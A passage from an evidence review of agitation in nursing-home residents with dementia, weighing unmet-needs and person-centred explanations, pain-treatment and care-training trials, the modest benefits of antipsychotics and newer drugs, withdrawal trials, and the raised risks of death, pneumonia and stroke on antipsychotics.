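Under Cohen-Mansfield's model, a carer looks for something the resident lacks. Kitwood's account also covers how the carer behaves while supplying it. A bored man still has reason to complain if the aide who gives him a jigsaw never looks at him. Kitwood's account also applies to the widower facing the wall, whose withdrawal may be a response to poor care even though nobody would call it agitation.

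Taken literally, the claim that other people confer personhood implies that neglect could take it away. Kitwood's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a woman remains a person however others treat her, rough handling can frighten her. *BPSD reconsidered*, a more recent paper on preserving personhood, urges clinicians to rule out unmet needs before they label a change in behaviour as a symptom of dementia, because the label can do harm.

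### When the brain damage may be the cause

Some agitation may come directly from brain damage and express no need. *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* describes the causes of such symptoms as largely unknown and lists changes in the brain alongside unmet needs and pain. The way residents walk may also depend on the disease. ATrainCEU's *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a training course and not a strong source, reports that people with frontotemporal dementia tend to pace and walk laps, while those with Alzheimer's wander more randomly. Boredom alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

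A defender of the unmet-needs model can always reply that there was a need and nobody found it. Sometimes this is true, as it was of the man with the torn shoulder tendon. But if every failed search is taken to mean that a need was missed, no evidence could count against the model. When staff have treated a man's pain, ruled out infection, and tried both company and quiet, and he still shouts, brain damage becomes a more likely explanation than an unmet need.

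A resident who shouts because of brain damage, without an unmet need in the ordinary sense, may still be distressed. The damage may make him afraid for no outward reason, and he would then need relief as much as anyone. Or he may shout without feeling anything, in which case any benefit of quiet goes to his neighbours. Staff may be unable to tell which is true. Damage and circumstances probably also combine in many residents. For example, dementia may make a cold shower unbearable to someone who could once have tolerated it.

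### Four residents whose agitation had a findable cause

HHS OIG's review of inspections includes four residents for whom staff did find a likely cause. Two of them were ill, including the man with pneumonia who came back from hospital singing. A home that looked only at his behaviour could easily have credited his improvement to his higher antipsychotic dose.

The other was a woman who started an antipsychotic while she had a urinary tract infection. Such infections can cause delirium, and *Agitation Severity and Psychotropic Prescription in Acute Patients With Delirium* describes how delirium in people with dementia can bring restlessness, aggression and resistance to care. The home knew about the infection but never reconsidered the drug.

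The remaining two residents objected to how staff handled them. One was a 102-year-old woman whose home regarded her as "combative to care" when staff changed her incontinence brief. One nurse found that explaining what was happening made her calm and cooperative. Nursing staff said the antipsychotic "doesn't really work", so it did not even hide her distress.

Another woman disliked the spray of the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. She still received antipsychotics. Nobody recorded the cup in her care plan, where an aide washing her for the first time could have read about it.

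Both women's cases fit Kitwood's account at least as well as Cohen-Mansfield's. An activity programme would not have helped someone whom staff undressed without explanation. Four selected cases cannot show how often a search for a cause succeeds.

### Treating pain

The Norwegian trial by Husebo and colleagues is the best test of whether treating one source of distress reduces agitation. It compared eight weeks of pain treatment for 175 residents with usual care for 177 others. Doctors chose each resident's treatment partly based on the medication they already took and whether they could swallow. The options were paracetamol, low-dose morphine, a skin patch containing the opioid buprenorphine, and pregabalin, which treats nerve pain.

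At the end of treatment, agitation scores were 7.0 points lower in the group given painkillers than in the control group (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3), a reduction of 17%. Pain was 1.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then withdrew the painkillers, and the treated residents became more agitated again over the next four weeks. This makes it more likely that the painkillers caused the improvement, although staff who guessed that treatment had stopped might have expected more agitation and so noticed more of it.

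Morphine, buprenorphine and pregabalin can all make people drowsy, so sedation could explain the lower scores, as it did for the woman on quetiapine. Husebo and colleagues considered this. About a quarter of the treated residents took a sedating drug, and only three left the trial because of drowsiness and nausea. The treated group also did no worse than the control group in daily activities or on a test of thinking. The thinking test is a weak check, since residents averaged about 8 points out of 30 and their scores had little room to fall. More persuasive evidence is that 63% of the treated residents received paracetamol, which does not sedate, as their step of the protocol.

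Only 59% of the treated group had clinically relevant pain at the start. Staff may have missed pain in some of the others, but the rest presumably had little pain to relieve, so the average benefit may understate how much treatment helps residents who are in pain. However, some symptoms also improved in the control group, perhaps because staff paid residents more attention during the study.

*The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that residents in more pain at the start were more irritable and less inhibited, but treating pain reduced neither symptom. Treatment did reduce aggression and restless movement, which had shown no association with pain. It also reduced delusions among residents who began with psychotic symptoms. Delusions seem to be a clear result of brain damage, so if a painkiller eases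 them, symptoms of damage are harder to distinguish from signs of need. However, these are secondary findings from many comparisons, and some may be due to chance.

Smaller pain trials cited by Husebo and colleagues gave mixed results. In a trial of 47 residents, opioids reduced agitation only in the older patients, and the trial lost many participants. In a trial of 25 residents, paracetamol did not directly improve agitation but made residents more active and sociable. A home that judged paracetamol by agitation scores would have called it a failure, though the changes in activity and sociability may have been signs that residents felt better.

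None of this justifies giving every agitated resident a painkiller and stopping there. In *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, Bonifer reports that the palliative care doctor Claud Regnard wrote to the journal that had published the Norwegian trial. Regnard argued that painkillers should come at the end of the search for a cause, because opioids carry risks such as constipation. But a long search leaves someone in pain while it goes on, and a short trial of paracetamol can itself be part of the search.

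### Changing the care

Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, tested a broader programme called WHELD. They randomised 69 UK nursing homes, with 847 residents, to the programme or to usual care. Two staff members in each WHELD home spent four days learning to plan care around each resident's abilities, work out what a distressed resident might need, and prompt doctors to review antipsychotics. They then taught their colleagues. The programme also aimed to give every resident an hour a week of activities that suited them.

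After nine months the researchers could assess 553 residents; most of the others had died. Compared with usual care, carers in the WHELD homes rated residents' quality of life 2.5 points better, on a scale from 31 to 124, and agitation was 4.3 points lower. Ballard's team acknowledge that both effects were small. Positive exchanges between staff and residents also increased more in the WHELD homes.

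Agitation fell, but measured unmet needs, pain and mood did not change. This fits poorly with the unmet-needs model, which holds that unmet needs cause agitation. The needs questionnaire may have been too crude to detect a small improvement. Residents may also have resisted less because staff treated them more kindly, which is closer to what Kitwood would predict. Or the training may have led staff to take a more charitable view of the same behaviour. The researchers who collected the ratings did not know which homes had the programme, and they avoided interviewing the specially trained staff, but the carers who supplied the ratings worked in those homes.

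WHELD helped residents with severe dementia the least. Their quality of life did not improve, and their agitation fell by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. A broader measure of symptoms did improve. Ballard and colleagues point out that the programme relies largely on talk.

Needs-based care has a similar limit. In *Efficacy of Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Agitation in Advanced Dementia*, Cohen-Mansfield, Thein and colleagues (2012) tested care matched to each resident's needs, such as boredom or pain, against a placebo in agitated residents of nine nursing homes. Cohen-Mansfield (2014) examined who was most likely to respond to this approach and concluded that residents at the lowest levels of functioning need better methods. Distress is also hardest to read in these residents.

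WHELD did not reduce antipsychotic use either. Ballard's team attribute this partly to low use at the start, which they put at under 10%. But their table lists 153 users among 847 residents, or 18%, so there was more room for a reduction than they suggest. They also note that the trial did little to educate the prescribing doctors.

Reviews of non-drug care are encouraging but not conclusive. In 2026 Knowable Magazine described a pooled analysis, led by the geriatrician Jennifer Watt, in which music therapy, massage and outdoor activity reduced agitation at least as well as drugs. That is a modest standard, because antipsychotics work little better than a placebo. The magazine calls the evidence mixed, because the studies are often small, hard to standardise and nearly impossible to blind. Watt's team, which helped to write Canadian guidelines in 2024, found little agreement among guidelines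 worldwide about what works best. Ballard and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five trials, which found that person-centred training reduced agitation and antipsychotic use but did not improve quality of life.

Experts generally regard non-drug care as low risk, and deaths in the WHELD trial did not differ significantly between the groups. However, WHELD homes reported 30 falls as serious adverse events, compared with 14 in the other homes. The paper does not test that difference, which may be due to chance, but residents who get up and do things have more opportunities to fall.

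### Assessing distress when speech fails

Staff should begin by asking residents, since many can still answer. Minyo and Judge (2020), in *Unmet Needs and Behavioral Expressions*, found that 12 people with mild to moderate dementia gave consistent answers about their needs and how much these distressed them. The sample is tiny, and consistent answers may not be accurate. But they also note that studies relying on carers' reports underestimate people's needs, so those reports are not a safe substitute for asking someone who can answer.

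When a resident can't say whether she is in pain, staff have to watch her for signs of it, preferably while she moves, because a woman with a bad hip may look comfortable until somebody bends her leg. On the pain scale used in the Norwegian trial, a carer guides the resident through five movements and looks for signs of pain, then adds any the carer has noticed over the past week.

A grimace can also come from fear, so an observed score needs checking. Liu and Lai (2014), in *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management*, describe protocols that check a score by trying a suitable treatment. If paracetamol lets the woman bend her leg without wincing, pain was the likely cause. The serial trial intervention, an American protocol, takes a stepwise approach of this kind, and *The implementation of the serial trial intervention for pain and challenging behaviour*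 reports that it reduced both discomfort and behavioural symptoms. Husebo and colleagues are less encouraging about needs-based protocols in general, citing a study of 114 residents in which one such protocol failed to replicate an earlier success.

Sedation interferes with all of these methods. A drowsy woman may not answer or flinch, and staff may see no change when they give her a painkiller. They should examine her when she is most awake, and record her hours of alertness with any pain or agitation score. They can also watch for signs of comfort, such as eating with appetite, laughing or reaching for someone's hand. Relief should bring more of these signs, while a drug that only sedates her will probably bring fewer.

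## Whether the drugs relieve distress

Most trials of antipsychotics in dementia score symptoms reported by a relative or nurse, and researchers have rarely asked the patients how they felt. If scores fall further on the drug than on placebo, the drug probably changed behaviour. We have to infer from other results, such as drowsiness, quality of life and what happens when patients stop taking the drug, whether it also made them feel better.

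### CATIE-AD

The best-known trial is CATIE-AD, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. *Effectiveness of Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Alzheimer’s Disease* (Schneider, Tariot and colleagues, 2006) describes 421 people whose delusions, hallucinations, aggression or agitation were, in a doctor's opinion, bad enough to justify an antipsychotic. They lived at home or in assisted living, although about one in six needed as much care as a nursing home gives. The researchers randomly assigned them to olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or placebo, and the doctors did not know which treatment each person was taking.

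Earlier trials kept patients on a drug for 6 to 12 weeks whether or not it helped, and then compared average scores. In CATIE-AD, doctors could adjust the dose, and after two weeks they could stop the treatment if the patient was not doing well enough. The main outcome was how long patients stayed on their first treatment, up to 36 weeks. A doctor who keeps prescribing a drug presumably thinks it does more good than harm, so this outcome was meant to reflect both benefits and harms.

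| | Olanzapine | Quetiapine | Risperidone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weeks before stopping for any reason | 8.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Median weeks before stopping for lack of benefit | 22.1 | 9.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 |
| Stopped because of side effects or death | 24% | 16% | 18% | 5% |
| Still on the treatment and at least minimally improved at 12 weeks | 32% | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| Drowsy | 24% | 22% | 15% | 5% |

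No drug did significantly better than placebo on the main outcome. Olanzapine and risperidone had some effect, since doctors took much longer to stop them for lack of benefit than to stop placebo. But patients on these drugs were about four times as likely as those on placebo to stop because of side effects, and the two differences cancelled out. The differences in improvement at 12 weeks could easily be due to chance.

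The trial's design may have understated the benefit. Patients who stopped their first treatment could try another in a second phase, which gave doctors a reason to switch early. Doctors also used low doses of quetiapine, between a quarter and a half of those in two earlier nursing home trials.

The drugs did better on symptom scores. At their last assessment on the first treatment, patients on risperidone had improved by 11.6 points on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory and those on placebo by 4.2, from an average of about 37 out of a possible 144. The investigators thought a gap that size probably mattered to patients. Risperidone and olanzapine mainly reduced hostility, suspicion and uncooperativeness. They had less effect on a group of symptoms that included anxiety and tension, which are closer to distress. Patients on olanzapine also became more withdrawn than those on placebo, which a busy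 carer could mistake for calm.

CATIE-AD also measured functioning and quality of life after 12 weeks in patients who were still on their first treatment. Caregivers rated quality of life using questions about matters such as cheerfulness, enjoyment of activities and freedom from distress. None of the drugs improved these ratings compared with placebo, and none reduced the time caregivers spent on care. Patients on olanzapine managed everyday activities worse than those on placebo. The quality-of-life ratings were CATIE-AD's closest test of relief, but a weak one, because they again came from caregivers and covered only about 30 to 50 patients per group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The investigators accepted that mild sedation may have contributed to the better behaviour scores and that they could not tell how much.

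### The average effect

Cochrane, a network of researchers that pools medical evidence, combined 24 trials with 6,090 participants in a 2021 review. Its summary, *Do antipsychotic medicines reduce agitated behaviour and psychotic symptoms*, gives the effects as standardised mean differences, which let researchers combine trials that used different scales. Each is the difference between the drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

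For the newer, atypical drugs, the effect was 0.21 on agitation and 0.11 on psychosis (delusions and hallucinations). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person on the drug will have a better agitation score than a randomly chosen person on placebo about 56 times in 100, and a better psychosis score about 53 times in 100. If the drug had no effect, both figures would be 50.

The estimates for older drugs such as haloperidol were larger, at 0.36 for agitation and 0.29 for psychosis, but they come from a few small trials. Cochrane has very little confidence in the agitation estimate and limited confidence in the psychosis estimate.

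The newer drugs also nearly doubled the risk of drowsiness. If 5 people in 100 became drowsy on placebo, as in CATIE-AD, about 10 in 100 would on one of these drugs. The drugs reduced agitation slightly, and had even less effect on the delusions and hallucinations they were developed to treat. If they calmed people chiefly by removing frightening beliefs, we would expect psychosis to improve at least as much as agitation. Sedation is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the benefit, but this isn't proof, because the agitation and psychosis results come largely from different groups of patients and their margins of error overlap.

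Doctors who have watched a patient settle on risperidone may find these numbers hard to believe, but on an ordinary ward they can't see how the same patient would have done without the drug. Cochrane's explanation for the improvement is that symptoms often get better by themselves, as they did in the placebo groups. Families and staff tend to ask for help when symptoms are at their worst, so the next month is likely to be better whatever the doctor prescribes.

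### Brexpiprazole

The FDA's approval of brexpiprazole in 2023 rested mainly on two 12-week, fixed-dose trials that measured agitation with the Cohen-Mansfield inventory. *Brexpiprazole for the Treatment of Agitation in Alzheimer Dementia* (Lee, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2023) reports the more favourable one, which had 345 participants. Scores fell by 22.6 points on the drug and 17.3 on placebo, a difference of 5.3. In the earlier trial, 2 milligrams a day reduced scores by 3.8 points more than placebo, and 1 milligram did no better than placebo.

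Bakir, Sudo and Gobbo, in *Brexpiprazole for agitation in alzheimer's disease*, pooled three trials with 1,028 patients and found an average advantage of 3.0 points on an inventory that goes up to 203. A resident who went from screaming several times a day to screaming once or twice a week would score 3 points lower, and most families would welcome that change. But the score would also fall by 3 points if three behaviours each became slightly less frequent, and families might not notice.

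An average advantage of 3 points could equally reflect a large benefit to a few people or a tiny benefit to everyone. For example, the average would be 3 points if one patient in ten improved by 30 points because of the drug and the other nine gained nothing. Bakir and colleagues' other results are discouraging. Brexpiprazole had no significant effect on the nursing home version of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, and its effect on clinicians' ratings of overall severity was small and of borderline statistical significance.

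*Defining a clinically meaningful within-patient change threshold for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* reports that caregivers regard any reduction in how often agitated behaviours occur as a meaningful improvement. Caregivers' opinions matter because they do the work and get hit, but they are not the patients. In *Efficacy of brexpiprazole on agitation in patients with dementia*, Brubaker, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined patients with the behaviours that unpaid caregivers find "most bothersome". These included hitting and spitting, but also repetitive questions and constant "unwarranted" requests for attention or help. A frightened woman who stops asking for help counts as a success on this list, even if she is still afraid. All six researchers worked for Otsuka or Lundbeck, the companies that sell the drug.

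Brexpiprazole is less sedating than olanzapine or quetiapine, so drowsiness is a less convincing explanation for its effect. *Brexpiprazole treatment for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia*, a later trial with 410 participants, also favoured the drug, but a quarter of those on 2 milligrams left because of adverse events, compared with 17% on placebo and 12.5% on 1 milligram.

### Dextromethorphan-bupropion and citalopram

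On 30 April 2026 the FDA approved Auvelity, the second drug for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia and the first that is not an antipsychotic. It combines dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant, with bupropion, an antidepressant. Unlike the label of brexpiprazole, the first drug approved for this use, its label has no boxed warning about deaths in elderly people with dementia. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) welcomed the approval.

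In its announcement, the FDA described two successful trials. The application included four, according to BioWorld's *Axsome’s Auvelity cleared for large Alzheimer’s agitation market*, and one of the other two failed. These are the results of the two trials that compared five-week changes on the inventory:

| Trial | Fall in score on the drug | Fall in score on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
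| ADVANCE-1 | 15.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| ADVANCE-2 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 1.2 (not significant) |

Even in the successful trial, patients on placebo improved three-quarters as much as those on the drug.

The other two trials, including the second one the FDA described, tested whether patients who had already improved on Auvelity would relapse without it. In one of them, about 10% of patients who stayed on the drug relapsed over 24 weeks, compared with about 30% of those who switched to placebo, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Dextromethorphan and Bupropion (AUVELITY)*, an article from the advocacy group Public Citizen. That is a better result than the five-week scores would suggest, but it applies only to people who had responded to the drug, and most of those who switched to placebo did not relapse.

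Public Citizen rates Auvelity "Do Not Use" for agitation and gives brexpiprazole the same rating. It argues that Auvelity's benefit in ADVANCE-1, which it rounds down to three points, is unlikely to matter to patients or caregivers, and that the drug has serious risks. The FDA warns of seizures and raised blood pressure. Public Citizen also points out that the trial results had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal by July 2026, so outside researchers have had little chance to check them. BioWorld quotes stock analysts who expect Auvelity to take market share quickly because of its cleaner label. The missing warning is an advantage, but a safer drug can still do little for distress, and nobody knows how dextromethorphan reduces agitation, if it does. Drowsiness is a common side effect, so the question about sedation applies to this drug too.

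Some doctors prescribe the antidepressant citalopram off-label instead. *A Narrative Review of Studies Comparing Efficacy and Safety of Citalopram* cites an analysis of 36 trials in which the odds of a response, compared with placebo, were 1.6 times as high on citalopram and twice as high on risperidone. The margins of error overlap too much to show which drug is better.

### What happens when the drug stops

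If an antipsychotic is controlling a resident's symptoms, the symptoms should return when she stops taking it. Devanand and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Relapse Risk after Discontinuation of Risperidone in Alzheimer's Disease*. They gave risperidone to 180 people with Alzheimer's disease who had psychosis or agitation. After 16 weeks, they randomly assigned 110 of those who had responded to stay on the drug or switch to placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which.

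Over the next 16 weeks, 60% of those on placebo relapsed, compared with 33% of those still taking risperidone. Some patients who had stayed on the drug then switched to placebo, and 48% of them relapsed in the following 16 weeks, compared with 15% of those who continued. The second comparison involves only 40 people, but relapse was more common on placebo in both. Risperidone was still controlling symptoms in some of these patients after eight months.

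The results also show that many people did not need the drug. Four in ten of those who switched at the first opportunity did not relapse. All of them had appeared to respond to risperidone, so their doctors would have had good reason to believe it was working.

Most residents on antipsychotics have not passed such a test. Many have taken the drug for months or years, and nobody may remember whether it helped. Cochrane's *Withdrawal versus continuation of long-term antipsychotic drug use* (Van Leeuwen et al., 2018) reviewed ten trials that included such patients, with 632 participants in total. It concluded that stopping may make little or no difference to overall symptoms for most people. Those who began with severe symptoms, or whose psychosis or aggression had clearly improved on the drug, were more likely to get worse after stopping, while those with milder symptoms may have become less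 agitated. The evidence is low quality because the trials were small and differed in design.

Other reviews broadly agree. *Pharmacotherapy of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia* cites a meta-analysis by Declercq and colleagues, which found that patients could stop long-term antipsychotics without their behaviour getting worse, though the review warns that symptoms can return. *Comparative Efficacy, Safety, Tolerability, and Effectiveness of Antipsychotics* describes a study in which most patients' behaviour scores stayed stable after they stopped risperidone or olanzapine.

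A doctor therefore cannot tell from a chart whether a resident still needs her antipsychotic, but can find out by slowly lowering the dose and watching her. But withdrawal trials, like the others, rely on symptoms that raters can see or hear about, so raters would count the woman with the painful hip as having relapsed if she screamed again without quetiapine.

### The case for the drugs

*A narrative review of the pharmacological management of psychosis in Alzheimer's disease* (Matthews, Priest and colleagues, 2021) calls delusions and hallucinations one of the most distressing ordeals for patients with the disease. A man with dementia who believes that the aides are poisoning him may refuse food and spend his days in fear, and reassurance from the people he suspects is unlikely to help. A drug that weakens his belief, or makes him care less about it, actually relieves his distress.

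*Advances in the Diagnosis and Management of Psychotic Symptoms in Neurodegenerative Diseases* describes a trial of 487 nursing home residents with Alzheimer's disease and psychosis, in which 10 milligrams of aripiprazole a day reduced psychotic symptoms more than placebo did. The average effect on psychosis across all trials is close to zero, so this result may be partly due to chance. But a few people could still benefit greatly, and Devanand's trial suggests that some do.

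Other residents are dangerous. A strong man who believes his roommate is a burglar can kill him. Homes may also discharge residents they can't manage. The evidence for risperidone is better when residents are aggressive. *The Use of Antipsychotic Drugs for Treating Behavioral Symptoms in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that it significantly reduced aggression and that the UK has approved it for short-term treatment of behavioural symptoms in dementia. Manatt's *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, which an advocacy group supported, argues that antipsychotics are "clinically appropriate or even essential" for some residents and that federal pressure to reduce their use denies treatment to people who need it.

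One argument for sedating a person with dementia is that the drug relieves his distress. A separate argument is that it protects the people around him, which can be true even if it does nothing for his distress. Protecting a roommate is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that sedation relieves the patient's distress. Cochrane's reviewers recommend that doctors considering an antipsychotic to sedate a patient with severe and dangerous symptoms discuss this openly with the patient and the legal representative.

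The American Psychiatric Association's 2016 guideline accepts both arguments but limits them. Outside emergencies, it recommends an antipsychotic for agitation or psychosis in dementia only under these conditions:

- The symptoms are severe or dangerous, or they cause the patient significant distress.
- The clinician has looked for causes such as pain and has reviewed how the patient responded to non-drug care.
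- The clinician has discussed the likely benefits and risks with the patient, where possible, and with whoever decides on the patient's behalf.
- Treatment starts at a low dose and rises only to the lowest dose that works.
- If an adequate dose brings no clear improvement in four weeks, the clinician tapers the drug and stops it.
- If the drug does help, the clinician still tries to taper it within four months, unless symptoms returned on an earlier attempt. Monthly checks continue during the taper and for at least four months afterwards.

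The two time limits fit the trial evidence well. The first protects patients whom the drug does not help, and the second protects those who would have improved anyway, who may be the majority. However, the first condition is looser than it looks, because a symptom can qualify by being severe or dangerous even if it does not distress the patient.

### What a trial would have to measure

Ordinary behaviour scores cannot distinguish relief from sedation, but a better trial could. It would first have to record when and for how long each participant is awake. Wrist-worn motion sensors can help, but they can record an awake person as asleep if a drug slows their movement, so somebody would also have to check alertness in person.

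Researchers could then measure distress during waking hours. A woman might be awake for 14 hours a day and visibly distressed for 7 of them. On one drug she is awake for 8 hours and distressed for 4. On another she is still awake for 14 hours and distressed for 4. A rater who counts only hours of distress would give the two drugs the same score. Yet on the first drug she is still distressed for half her waking day, and her hours without distress fall from 7 to 4, while on the second they rise to 10. The first drug is much worse for her than the second, though it may still help, since she has three fewer hours of distress and the extra sleep may do her good if it comes at night.

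Participants who can answer should rate their own fear, pain and mood. For the others, trained observers who do not know which treatment each person is receiving could watch for signs of pleasure as well as distress. Someone should also examine every participant for pain before the trial starts.

Drowsiness can also undermine blinding. A nurse who sees a resident nodding off at lunch can guess that the resident is not on placebo, and the guess may bias the nurse's ratings. A trial could address this by adding a third group that takes a sedating drug with no antipsychotic effect. If the antipsychotic reduced distress more than that drug did in people who were equally drowsy, sedation could not explain the difference. However, an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let researchers sedate frail people for the sake of a comparison. The next best option would be to check whether patients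 who never became drowsy still improved more on the antipsychotic than on placebo. This would be weaker evidence, because the people a drug makes drowsy are probably frailer to begin with.

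## What the drugs cost residents

Antipsychotics raise the risk of death in people with dementia. The evidence for this is stronger than for most findings about these drugs, because it comes from randomised trials and because counting deaths, unlike scoring agitation, doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

### Deaths in the placebo-controlled trials

In April 2005 the FDA advisory *Deaths with Antipsychotics in Elderly Patients with Behavioral Disturbances* reported an analysis of 17 trials of olanzapine, aripiprazole, risperidone or quetiapine in elderly people with dementia and disturbed behaviour. The trials included 5,106 patients according to the advisory, or 5,377 according to a later FDA account. In 15 of the 17, more people died on the drug than on placebo. The drugs raised the risk of death to about 1.6 to 1.7 times the risk on placebo. Most of the deaths came from heart problems,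 such as heart failure, or from infections, mainly pneumonia.

The drug label *Seroquel (quetiapine fumarate) Tablets* reports that about 4.5% of patients on one of these drugs died over a typical ten-week trial, compared with about 2.6% on placebo. That is roughly one additional death for every 53 people treated for ten weeks.

A doctor could easily miss this. Over ten weeks, she would expect two or three deaths among 53 patients on the drug and one or two among 53 similar patients not taking it. Because the patients would all be old and ill, none of the deaths would look unusual.

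Lon Schneider, who also led CATIE-AD, published a meta-analysis with colleagues later that year, *Risk of Death With Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Treatment for Dementia* (2005). It pooled 15 trials, nine of them unpublished. On the drugs, 3.5% of patients died, compared with 2.3% on placebo, or about one extra death per 83 people treated. The odds of death were 1.54 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.23). This is a smaller effect than the FDA found, but the two results are compatible. They draw on many of the same trials, so neither independently confirms the other. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, Schneider's team could not work out how the drugs led to death because it lacked data on individual patients.

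Both analyses may understate the number of extra deaths in nursing homes, because residents are often frailer than people who join trials. If the drugs multiply everyone's risk of death by the same amount, they cause twice as many extra deaths in a group whose risk was already twice as high.

### What the boxed warning does

The extra deaths occurred with drugs from three chemical classes, so the FDA concluded that the cause was probably something all atypical antipsychotics do. It asked manufacturers to add a boxed warning to all of them, including those that nobody had studied properly in dementia. It had already warned in 2003 about strokes in the risperidone trials.

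In June 2008 the FDA extended its boxed warning to older antipsychotics such as haloperidol, on weaker evidence than it had for the newer ones. The FDA's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* (2008) describes two studies of Canadian health records, one of 27,259 people with dementia in Ontario and the other of 37,241 older people in British Columbia who took antipsychotics for any reason. In both, people on the older drugs died at least as often as people on the newer ones. The FDA judged the studies too weak to show that the older drugs were worse, but concluded from the evidence as a whole that both groups of drugs shared an increased risk of death.

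The warning requires manufacturers to state on the label that these drugs increase the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia-related psychosis and are not approved for that condition. Under the 2008 notice, doctors should also discuss the risk with patients, families and caregivers. But doctors may still prescribe the drugs off-label to residents with dementia.

Clinicians do not always discuss the drugs' risks with families. A teaching text for pharmacists from UConn (2026) opens with an imagined customer who finds the boxed warning the day after collecting her father's prescription and asks why nobody mentioned it. The warning's heading could also mislead her, because it refers to "dementia-related psychosis", whereas the FDA's trials enrolled people with a range of behavioural disorders. If her father shouts but has no delusions, she might conclude that the warning doesn't apply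 to him.

### Continuing or stopping: DART-AD

The FDA's trials lasted only weeks, while many residents take antipsychotics for years. For a longer British trial, the dementia antipsychotic withdrawal trial (DART-AD), Clive Ballard and colleagues recruited 165 care home residents with Alzheimer's disease who already took an antipsychotic. According to The Practitioner's *Antipsychotics should be used with caution in dementia* (2009), 37 withdrew before the trial period began. For 12 months, half of the remaining 128 continued their drug, usually risperidone or haloperidol, and half switched to placebo. The researchers continued to record deaths after the 12 months ended.

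| Time since the start | Alive, continued the drug | Alive, switched to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 70% | 77% |
| 24 months | 46% | 71% |
| 36 months | 30% | 59% |

Over the whole follow-up, people who continued treatment died at about 1.7 times the rate of those in the placebo group (placebo-to-treatment ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.95). This is close to the FDA's figure for the first ten weeks.

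These survival differences are alarming, but the trial was small. The confidence interval ranges from a very large effect to almost none, and the third-year figures are based on few people. The largest gaps also appeared after the 12 months of assigned treatment, when doctors were free to change prescriptions, so it is unclear how much of the drugs each group was taking by then. The result is good evidence that long-term treatment is dangerous, but the size of the risk remains uncertain. Alzforum's *Antipsychotics on Trial Again* reports that Ballard's team called for an end to "unnecessary and prolonged prescribing".

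Stopping the drugs can also cause harm, because some people relapse. Roche, Naran and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia*, point out that Cochrane's reassuring 2018 review mainly compared how many people dropped out of each group and never pooled the risk of relapse. A doctor weighing a resident's survival against the return of terrifying delusions therefore has less evidence than Cochrane's conclusion suggests.

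### Pneumonia, strokes and fractures

Trials rarely include enough people to measure less common harms, so researchers look for them in health records. Mok, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*, used the records of 173,910 people in England diagnosed with dementia. They matched each of 35,339 people who started an antipsychotic with up to 15 others who were not taking one and whose dementia had been diagnosed at about the same time. They then adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses and other medicines.

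The hazard ratios below compare the rates at which people had each event, so 2 means twice the rate. They apply to current use, which the researchers defined as the 90 days after a prescription. The last column is the difference between the two percentages.

| Event | Hazard ratio | Within 180 days, users | Within 180 days, non-users | Extra cases per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.19 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 38 |
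| Stroke | 1.61 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 11 |
| Acute kidney injury | 1.72 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 9 |
| Fracture | 1.43 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6 |
| Heart failure | 1.27 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 4 |
| Blood clot in a vein | 1.62 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3 |
| Heart attack | 1.28 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1 |

Pneumonia accounts for more extra cases than all the other outcomes in the table combined. Mok and colleagues estimate one additional case of pneumonia for every nine patients treated over the first 180 days, which seems too high. Their figure matches the difference between the two groups' yearly rates, so it would take nine people a full year at the early rate to produce one extra case. The percentages in the table imply about one extra case per 26 people over 180 days, which is still a serious risk for a drug with such a small average benefit.

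The danger seemed greatest in the first week, when users developed pneumonia at ten times the rate of non-users. The ratio fell to 3.4 for the rest of the first month and to 1.7 in the second year. The drugs probably didn't cause all of the first-week excess. Pneumonia in an old person often causes delirium before it causes a cough, so a doctor may prescribe an antipsychotic for the delirium and diagnose the pneumonia days later. Because the drug comes first in the records, it appears to be the cause. The man with pneumonia in HHS OIG's review shows how easily this can happen.

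Undiagnosed pneumonia can't explain a higher rate of pneumonia a year later. The drugs can plausibly cause pneumonia because they make people drowsy and interfere with swallowing, so food or saliva gets into the lungs. A review in The Carlat Report, a newsletter for psychiatrists, lists this kind of pneumonia among their risks.

### Why cohort studies can mislead

People who receive antipsychotics differ from people who don't, and some of those differences can themselves cause death. This problem is called confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the drug also affects the outcome.

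An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a drug has no effect on death. Of 1,000 residents, 200 are seriously ill, and 20% of these will die this year, compared with 5% of the other 800. Illness makes people agitated, so doctors give the drug to 100 of the ill residents and 100 of the others. Among these 200 people, 25 die, or 12.5%. Among the 800 who don't get the drug, 55 die, or 6.9%. The drug appears to make death 1.8 times as likely, even though it has no effect.

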